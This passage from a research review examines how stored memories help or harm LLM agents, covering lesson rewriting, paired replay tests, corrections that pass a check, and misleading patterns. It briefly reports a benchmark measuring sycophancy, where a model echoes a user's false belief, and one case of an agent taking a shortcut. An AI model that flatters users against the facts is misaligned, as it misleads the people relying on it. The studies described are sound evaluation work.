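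The timing of retrieval can matter as much. In another version, the agent stored each lesson separately and searched for new ones during the task as well as at the start. In ALFWorld, it scored 79.5% after the harder task alone and 78.0% after both. It nearly matched full records on one type of task and kept most of that accuracy when the tasks changed. In BabyAI, however, it scored only 48.0% and 45.5%.

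### Lessons from other kinds of programming

*Memory Transfer Learning* tests memory reuse across a larger change of task. For each of six coding benchmarks, the agent retrieved memories only from other benchmarks. Without memory, GPT-5-mini solved an average of 52.3% of tasks within three attempts. The average rose to 53.4% with full records of commands and results, 53.8% with selected steps, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with general lessons.

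General lessons rank higher, but the differences are small. The largest gain on any one benchmark, 8.3 points, probably came from a single task, because scores on that benchmark move in steps of a twelfth. With the format kept the same, the scores for the most general and most specific lessons differed by 1.1 points.

Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the files first and testing a change before submitting it. Only 5.5% came from transferred algorithms. These results are less relevant to problems like the ones about tanks, where a lesson has to contain the method itself.

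The researchers also looked at tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it. They found three kinds of harmful transfer:

- *Domain-mismatched anchoring.* A memory resembles the task on the surface but has a different structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions.
- *False validation confidence.* The agent runs a remembered check and treats a pass as proof, although the task has stricter requirements.
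- *Misapplied best practice.* The agent follows a familiar routine that conflicts with the new task.

An agent can misapply even a generally worded lesson. In one case, an agent tried to use file-writing routines from the language R in a C++ program. In another, it misread a lesson about careful testing as a justification for a shortcut.

### Failing problems the model had already solved

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that turning solutions into lessons can make a model perform worse even when every solution is correct. They used puzzles modelled on the original ARC-AGI, which came before the interactive games described earlier. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers built the puzzles from six ways of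 selecting objects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and seven ways of changing them, such as recolouring them or hollowing them out.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Select 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory.
2. Show the model one puzzle at a time with a correct solution, and have it update its lessons after each.
3. Repeat this for ten rounds.
4. Have the model solve the same 19 puzzles with the lessons in its prompt.

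GPT-5.4 now solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles, compared with 18 when it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once. The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, but the model failed 9 of 19, or 47%. The abstract's figure is close to the model's success rate of 53%.

Chance probably explains part of the drop, because answers vary between runs and the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. In ten repeats of the experiment, the model averaged 55.8% when it updated its lessons after each puzzle and 70.0% when it wrote them all at once.

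A larger test is more convincing. It used 33 puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, the average had barely changed, at 55.1%, but the model failed all ten attempts on 11 of the 33 puzzles. This is unlikely to be luck, because a model with an even chance of solving a puzzle would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. To reach that average, the model must have solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have helped with some puzzles while preventing the model from solving others.

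### A lesson that lost its conditions

After ten rounds with the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4's memory contained a single lesson. It was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out each object inside. This method is sound for one type of puzzle, but the lesson left out which type.

Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. With the lesson in its prompt, the model wrote a program that looked for a frame and hollowed out whatever was inside. The program failed all ten tests and produced an empty grid on the example shown in the paper. Without the lesson, the model wrote a short program that passed all ten.

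Removing an old puzzle's colours, sizes and positions from the lesson did not prevent this error. The model applied a method too broadly because the lesson no longer included the conditions for using it.

A lesson can also become too vague to use. In another run, GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times after seeing a puzzle about recolouring the largest object. The first version included maximum size as an example of what to look for, but the last referred only to the maximum of some numeric attribute. The tank rule would become similarly vague if "subtract the inflow from the outflow" were rewritten as "combine the rates", because the agent would no longer know what to calculate.

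### Full solutions compared with rewritten lessons

In a separate test, GPT-5.4 received 400 solved puzzles and then attempted 50 new ones of the same six types. Zhang and colleagues varied what it could do to its memory after each solved puzzle:

| What the model does after each solved puzzle | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 38.6% |
| Adds lessons and rewrites old ones | 43.2% |
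| Adds lessons only | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the full solution and writes no lesson | 76.6% |

Full solutions did best, and lessons that the model kept rewriting were barely better than no memory. Stopping the rewriting recovered much of the loss, especially when the model could still delete bad lessons. Hiding the old lessons from the model helped even more here, probably because it could not build on earlier mistakes, but this stopped helping when the model processed eight puzzles at a time. The smaller gaps are uncertain because one puzzle is worth two points.

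The test may have favoured full solutions because the new puzzles were of the same types as the old ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, full records also beat lessons when the agent worked only on the harder type of task, but not when it worked only on the easier one. The choice of records may matter too. In a separate test of very long prompts, GPT-5.4 scored only 43.4% when given 400 randomly chosen solved puzzles.

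The comparison gave similar results in ALFWorld. GPT-5.4-mini solved 51.6% of the tasks without memory, 57.1% to 75.3% with three systems that write lessons, and 91.1% with a summary of each old record. But in AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a lesson system scored highest with two of the four models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four stronger or newer models in a coding agent that could manage its memory freely. All four improved at first and later declined. GPT-5.5 solved 39 of 50 puzzles without memory, 40 at its best with memory, and 34 after 400 updates. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 14 to 20, then fell to 9. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 20 to 29, then fell to 24, which was still better than no memory. Comparing the last result with the best of several exaggerates any decline, because the best is partly luck, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's drop is too large to dismiss as luck.

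### Writing new guidance for each task

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe how a bad lesson can come back after an agent deletes it. Suppose an agent saves the rule "divide the volume by the outflow" and uses it on several tanks with running taps. It then deletes the rule but keeps the records of those attempts. A model that later draws lessons from the records may write the same rule again. They call this error reproduction. Wrong answers can also spread through the raw records themselves, but in error reproduction the error returns as a newly written rule.

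Their system, Anti-Persistence, keeps records and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent follows these steps:

1. Choose how to use the old records: directly, or as the basis for action patterns, a strategy, or warnings about past failures.
2. Retrieve up to five suitable records, plus a success for contrast if the guidance will consist of warnings.
3. Write guidance for the current task, unless it is using the records directly.
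4. Attempt the task, save the new record and result, and discard the guidance.

To choose among the four methods, the agent normally looks at its results on up to ten similar tasks and gives each method a score:

U = r + c√(ln N / n)

Here r is the method's average reward, weighted toward similar and recent tasks. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if the agent wrote guidance. N is the number of similar tasks, n is how many of them used the method, and c is 0.5. The second term favors methods the agent has rarely used. With ten similar tasks, it adds 0.54 to a method used twice and 0.38 to one used four times.

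Writing the guidance at this point, rather than saving it in advance, lets the model compare the old and new problems. If the new tank fills at 8 litres a minute and drains at 3, the model can check those rates against the old ones before it recommends the formula, though it must still recognize that the difference matters.

Wang and colleagues tested three open models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Stored records gave 53.5%, stored lessons 49.0%, and both together 49.3%. The basic agent without memory averaged about 40.6%, so stored lessons still helped overall. Anti-Persistence used about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for stored records.

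They also ran a version that wrote the same kinds of guidance but saved it for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance was better in all four cases, and the weaker model benefited most. The evidence that errors carry over from one lesson to another is much weaker. Lessons were more often associated with failure if they came from records made while the agent was using other lessons associated with failure. The difference was as much as 55 percentage points, with Llama 4 Scout in ALFWorld. But difficult tasks could explain both associations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked these totals against the detailed logs.

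### Linking each lesson to its record

WikiTrace, the system Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) present in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, keeps both the lessons and the full record of each run. Each lesson includes what to do, when it applies and which run it came from, with links to the full record and to a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. A model writes at most three lessons per run and never rewrites them, which avoids the damage that Zhang and colleagues found.

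The agent starts each task with all the lessons in its prompt. It is instructed to open the underlying record whenever an action fails, or if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson, or comes from a failed run.

An ALFWorld task shows why this can help. Another memory system had saved a rule that a task involving a lamp is finished once the object is next to the lit lamp. The run that the system drew the rule from contradicts it, but the agent had only the rule, so it stopped too early and failed a task it could solve without memory.

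Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks. The average score was 79.5% without memory and 80.3 to 81.7% with three existing lesson systems. WikiTrace's lessons alone raised it to 87.0%, which was most of the gain, and adding access to the records raised it to 90.2%.

They also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. It failed 6.5% of them with the lessons alone and 4.5% with both the lessons and the records. When the agent tried again without memory, it failed 9.7%, which means that many of the failures with memory would have happened anyway.

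To look for causes, they had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 355 failures, across five memory systems, on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. It attributed 184 of them (52%) to a memory that the agent had followed:

- 70 to a lesson that was wrong
- 41 to a valid lesson applied outside its scope
- 45 to a valid lesson that the agent misused
- 28 to following one memory when a better one was available

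Access to the records cut the failures from wrong or out-of-scope lessons from 26 to 13.

WikiTrace would still have difficulty with the tank that never empties. The lesson V/(a − b) has every detail needed for the calculation, comes from a successful run and might not conflict with any other lesson, so the agent may have no reason to open the record. The record would show that the old outflow was greater than the old inflow, but not that the formula works only when this is true. Unless the model that wrote the lesson had included that condition, the agent would see no sign of a problem until it got an answer of −48 minutes.

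## Testing whether a memory caused the error, and letting the agent decline it

A wrong answer after retrieval doesn't prove that the memory caused the error, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. This holds even when the memory seems the obvious explanation, as when an agent retrieves the tank formula and then answers −48 minutes.

### Running the task with and without the memory

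The basic test is paired replay, in which the same model attempts the same task twice, once with a particular memory in its prompt and once with no memory, while everything else stays the same. A task is "rescued" if the model solves it only with the memory, and "broken" if the model solves it only without the memory.

Suppose that a model attempts 100 new tank problems, each with and without a stored case (the numbers are invented):

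| | Right with the case | Wrong with the case |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 78 | 12 |
| Wrong without it | 4 | 6 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. The model newly fails twelve problems and newly solves four, a net loss of eight. If the case made no difference, each of those 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 12 or more would be new failures only about 4% of the time.

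Some answers change from run to run even without the case. If a second set of runs without it also fails five of the 90 problems, then chance probably explains about five of the twelve failures and the memory about seven. To find out which failures the memory caused, a tester has to repeat each problem with and without the case. If the agent answered correctly nine times out of ten without the case and two times out of ten with it, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

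The search can also spoil the comparison, because an agent that searches again after a tester edits a stored case may retrieve different cases. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) reports that on one set of arithmetic word problems, such reruns retrieved the same entries only about 1% of the time. The researchers therefore held the retrieved entries fixed and compared repaired versions with deliberately corrupted ones. Of 105 results that involved an edited entry, the repaired version did better in 14 and worse in 8. If the two versions were equally likely to do better, a split at least that favourable would occur about one time in seven, although a different test in the paper gave a probability of only 0.2%.

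### Changing only the values

Paired replay shows that a memory did harm, but not how. A direct test for value copying adds three steps:

1. Store a correct solution, then change only the problem's values, so that the method still works but the answer is different.
2. Run the new problem with and without the stored case.
3. Count how often the output equals the old answer in each condition.

The tester should choose new values so that each kind of error produces a different answer. With the 240-litre and 350-litre tanks, the right answer is 50, copying gives 48, and none of the six mixtures of old and new values gives either number. If nine of the twelve broken answers equalled the stored answer, and the model never gave that answer without the case, copying would be the likely explanation. The tester could also change the stored answer from 48 to 47. If the output changed to 47 too, the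 model must have taken it from the case rather than from its training data. Huang and colleagues counted old answers on MATH-Perturb, but only in runs where the model could not see the original solution.

To test for an overextended method, the tester changes a condition instead, for example by swapping the tank's two rates. *MemHarness* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model write such tests for household tasks. The model must change only one fact, so that a retrieved memory no longer applies.

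*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a failure on a test of this kind. In the remembered arithmetic problem, the agent had to double a total for Tuesday. The new problem kept most of the wording but set the doubling aside and asked only for the total, which was 61. The agent recognised in its working that 61 was correct, but still doubled it and answered 122. A tester looking only for copied answers could have missed this error, because the agent overextended a remembered method.

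### Storing only corrections that passed a check

Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, describe a memory made up of tested corrections. It requires tasks that a program can check, such as code with tests or database queries with known results. In their main example, a question asks for people aged at least 18, but the agent's query says "age > 18" and so leaves out everyone who is exactly 18. The system handles this as follows:

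1. After the failure, the model proposes up to four small edits, such as changing ">" to ">=".
2. The system runs each edit from a copy of the same starting state and scores the result from 0 to 1.
3. It can save an edit only if the score improves by more than 0.05. The record holds both versions, the results of the check, and a condition for reuse, here that the request includes the boundary value.
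4. On a later task, the model first drafts an answer without memory. The search removes records whose conditions don't fit and offers up to three of the others.
5. A small neural network, the selector, picks one record or none. If it picks none, the draft goes ahead unchanged.

The selector learns from 2,000 practice decisions. It earns 1 point when the agent solves a task and loses 0.15 for each check the agent runs, 0.25 for each failed attempt and a little for each token, so it scores better by skipping a record when the draft already includes the boundary value. Pu and colleagues did not compare the selector with a simple fixed rule, so it is unclear how much the training adds.

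The model's instructions require it to write a condition that could be false for a similar-looking task, which BEAM's instructions for writing lessons did not. But COUNTERMEM tests only the correction, not the condition. If it corrected an agent that had ignored the inflow, the new calculation would pass on the 240-litre tank, but the model might write the condition "a tap is running", which also holds for the tank that never empties.

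Pu and colleagues ran paired tests on 120 tasks in each of five fields. With COUNTERMEM, the agent solved 94 more of the 600 tasks than it did without memory. With ReasoningBank, a system that stores general strategies, it solved 13 more. In formal verification, where the agent writes programs with machine-checked proofs, it gained 17 tasks with COUNTERMEM and lost 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

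They also shuffled the records between decisions, so the agent received valid corrections at the wrong moments. About four in five of the resulting changes did harm, compared with one in ten when the records matched the decisions.

### Look-alike tasks

To see where corrections carry over, Pu and colleagues used 60 pairs of old and new tasks for each of four conditions:

- *Same environment, new task.* The agent answers another question about the same database.
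- *New environment, new task.* The question concerns a different database.
- *Same error, new surface.* The agent could make the same mistake, but the wording or a column name is different.
- *Look-alike, changed condition.* The request looks much the same but asks for people strictly above 18, so changing ">" to ">=" would be wrong.

COUNTERMEM had a higher success rate than ReasoningBank in all four comparisons. Its rate was 67.4% in the same environment and 52.6% in a new one. On the look-alikes, it was 49.8%, against 36.4% for ReasoningBank, but with only 60 pairs, that 13-point gap could be due to chance.

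The look-alike condition is the closest to this report's subject, because the search finds a very similar case that the agent must not follow. Pu and colleagues measured harmful use, the share of the selector's chosen records that made the result worse. On look-alikes it was 11.8% with COUNTERMEM and 27.6% with ReasoningBank. They then removed the conditions from COUNTERMEM's records and from its search:

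| Harmful use | Ordinary tasks | Look-alike tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With conditions | 4.2% | 11.8% |
| Without conditions | 6.1% | 34.2% |

The conditions made little difference on ordinary tasks but prevented about two-thirds of the harm on look-alikes.

The true rate of harm may be higher. If a record changes the draft and the task remains unsolved, the system compares the result with the agent's previous checked attempt. If there was no previous attempt, it counts the record as neutral, even if the record spoiled a good first draft. A paired replay would detect this harm because it also runs the unchanged draft.

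The test also favours systems that store conditions. A language model wrote each look-alike to violate the condition already in the record, and the researchers kept it only if a check confirmed the violation. The 60 pairs therefore include no task that violates an unrecorded condition, like the one missing from the tank formula.

### A faulty memory, or a sound one in the wrong place

A harmful memory may need correcting, or the agent may just have used it on the wrong task. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, present DiscernMem, which tries to tell these apart. It works with teams of agents in which each member has a role and its own memories. After a task q, the whole team repeats it with just one memory m, and again with no memories. The effect of the memory is

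Δ = s(q; m) − s(q; ∅)

where s is the team's score from 0 to 1. Both runs use the same settings and random seed.

If Δ is below −0.01, a language model checks whether the task fits the memory's recorded conditions. If the task doesn't fit, the system keeps the rule and may add a situation in which to avoid it. If the task fits, the model compares the two runs and looks for a specific fault. When it finds one, it edits the rule and tests the new version on the failed task and up to three earlier ones.

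In one failure, the team had to move balls in a planning puzzle. The stored rule was to drop a ball only if the agent was carrying it and the target location was "reachable and valid". The puzzle didn't define which locations were valid, so the agent kept picking up and dropping the same ball. The team reached 75% of its goals without the rule and 50% with it. DiscernMem deleted the part about valid locations, which brought the score back to 75% and improved performance on a related task.

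The other failure involved a rule for questions about film directors, which was to keep only the directly credited director if a film listed several. The agent later retrieved this rule for a question about the composer of the film *Step Across the Border*. It had accepted the correct answer, Fred Frith, when run without the rule, but dismissed it as a director's name when run with the rule. DiscernMem kept the rule unchanged because it was sound for questions about directors, and the rule later helped with some of them.

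In this report's terms, the ball rule is an inherited mistake and the director rule is an overextended method. Deleting the director rule would have discarded a useful method, while restricting the ball rule to fewer puzzles would have left its fault in place. But a language model makes the diagnosis, and if it wrongly blames the situation, a faulty rule can survive. The system also never removes a situation from the "avoid" list.

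DiscernMem had the highest average score with all three team designs tested, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Its gains over having no memory depended on the baseline. With one design, it beat the published no-memory scores by about 13 points in both planning and coding. When Hao and colleagues ran their own system without memories, the gaps shrank to about 3 points in planning and 1 point in coding. Most of the 13-point gaps therefore came from other differences between the programs.

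### Do errors arise during retrieval or afterwards?

Many studies classify errors by checking whether the system had retrieved the right information before it answered, without running a paired replay. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, attribute most errors to retrieval. They asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, using nine combinations of storage and search methods. Retrieval failed on 11 to 46% of all questions, while the model misused relevant information on 4 to 8%. Misuse accounted for 8 to 33% of the wrong answers, and its share was highest when the search worked best.

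*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of the facts. In one example, the user once said that the Great Wall is visible from space and later asks whether it is. The benchmark also includes preferences that don't apply to the current task or that the user has since changed. In three memory systems that used the small model Qwen3-8B, 61 to 62% of errors came after successful retrieval.

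Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. LoCoMo questions are about something in an old conversation, so the model usually has to find the answer and repeat it. In most of MemSyco-Bench, the agent has to limit or ignore what it finds. Xiang and colleagues also examined four older benchmarks, including LoCoMo, and they too found that retrieval was the main problem there. Failed retrieval led to wrong answers on 47 to 66% of questions, while errors after successful retrieval occurred on 6 to 14%.

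The tank problem is more like MemSyco-Bench than LoCoMo, because the search easily finds the 240-litre case and repeating its answer would be a mistake. On LoCoMo, repeating the stored information is usually correct, so the low rate of misuse there is weak evidence about the risk of repeating a wrong answer.

But the 61 to 62% doesn't measure how often memory caused an error either. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B with the A-Mem memory system answered wrongly 64% of the time after successful retrieval. Without any memory, it was wrong on 51% of the same questions. Memory raised the error rate by about 13 points, so the model would probably have made many of those errors anyway.

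### Finding the step that went wrong

An error can also enter memory long before the agent gives a wrong answer. For example, an agent might leave out the inflow when it solves the first tank problem and later reuse that method on the second.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, look for such faults in systems that remember conversations. They record each operation that stores, changes, retrieves or uses information, and link the operations by the information that passes between them. They then try to find the earliest operation whose correction would have led to the right answer if everything after it had worked properly. To do this, a language model starts from the old messages most relevant to the question and its correct answer, and follows the links forward. The system doesn't rerun the later steps, because that would take a lot of computation and could introduce new errors.

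On 160 human-labelled failures, GPT-5.4 found the faulty operation 38% of the time. A cheaper version that searches the log by keyword found it 46% of the time, and reading the log in one go found it only 19% of the time. All three methods had access to the correct answer, so they are useful for repairing a system but not for catching an error as it happens.

The traces were useful even at this level of accuracy. A memory system's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 66.7% after three rounds of using the traces to decide which of its prompts to rewrite. It fell to 44.7% when prompts were rewritten without the traces.

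### Misleading patterns across many memories

Sometimes every memory is correct, but the agent can still infer a false connection from them as a group. In *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), whenever an agent's task is to heat something, it retrieves old records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. The agent may then learn to go there whenever a retrieved record mentions one, although the action is right only because the task is to heat something.

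The study covers three sources of such spurious correlations: a shared cause that appears in the records (here, the type of task), a shared cause missing from them, and selection. Selection occurs, for example, when an agent saves only the tank problems it has solved by dividing by the net outflow, so that every tank problem in its memory seems to require that formula.

With the A-Mem system, Qwen3.6-27B's success on household tasks rose from 51.9% to 76.3%, but it also relied more on misleading patterns. For patterns with a missing cause, that reliance rose from 7.3% to 61.8%. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a model with no memory has no stored pattern to follow.

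The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes the embeddings and needs no extra calls to the language model. When the agent stores an entry, CAMEL subtracts the average embedding of all entries stored at the same step, which removes some of what they share. It decides whether to save an entry by how novel it is, regardless of whether the task succeeded. At retrieval, it ranks an entry lower if its embedding depends heavily on features that vary more with the situation than with the content.

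With one memory system, success on the household tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, and reliance on patterns with a missing cause fell from 57.6% to 38.3%. But the last step only reorders the retrieved entries, so if the 240-litre tank is the only case retrieved, it still goes into the prompt.

### Telling the agent to ignore a memory

A simpler approach is to let the language model decide whether to use what it retrieves. AdaptiveMem instructs the model to do this for the traps in MemTrapBench. *PATH-Bench* (2026) shows the agent a retrieved item's full details if they apply directly, brief guidance if only the general pattern applies, and nothing otherwise. This reduced forgetting in every tested combination of three agents, two datasets and different histories. *CAVE-Mem* (2026) likewise checks when an experience applies, can reject it, and allows the agent to use none.

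General warnings are less reliable. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When the model had the full conversation, this instruction raised accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where memory conflicted with evidence. But on tasks that called for the user's preferences, it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points across the settings tested. Rechecking an answer doesn't help much if the misleading memory is still in the prompt, and asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse than the instruction, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

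### When a check costs more than solving the problem again

Any of these systems would be excessive for the tank problem. A one-line test is enough to reject the answer of 48 minutes, and the agent can then solve the problem without the stored case. A full replay also wastes computation when the model already solves a type of problem reliably on its own.

Replay makes more sense for a memory that the agent will use many times. Ten pairs of runs take 20 attempts. That adds 2% more attempts if the agent uses the memory 1,000 times, but if the agent uses it only five times, solving each problem again without it would take fewer attempts. Hao and colleagues found that on one set of factual questions, their teams never used 37 to 60% of the stored memories. Testing every memory before saving it would therefore waste much of the effort.

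DiscernMem needs one extra run for each memory the team used, plus one with no memories. A team of three with one memory each runs every task five times in total. If a memory needs repair, testing the edited versions can take up to 36 more runs. MemTrace used about 1.9 million tokens and four minutes per error with GPT-5.4, or 0.3 million tokens and one minute with the keyword version. This much computation can be reasonable for a fault that affects thousands of users, but not for one arithmetic question.

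Pu and colleagues compared COUNTERMEM with solving the current problem several times. Generating five answers and letting a language model choose one used 8.2 to 10.0 million tokens in total, while COUNTERMEM used 2.9 to 4.8 million and had higher average scores. These token counts do not include training the selector. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to repeated solving, because it did not use the program that could check the answers to choose among them. In a closer comparison, the agent tested edits on the current task but saved nothing. This raised the scores of two agents by 7.1 and 3.4 points, compared with 18.5 and 8.2 for the full system, so saving corrections did help.

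All the replay methods need a task that the agent can repeat and a program can score. They can't easily test a memory that affects open-ended advice or an action that the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment. For a payment, the agent can still calculate the amount from the new request before it looks at the old one, then stop if the two calculations give different amounts.
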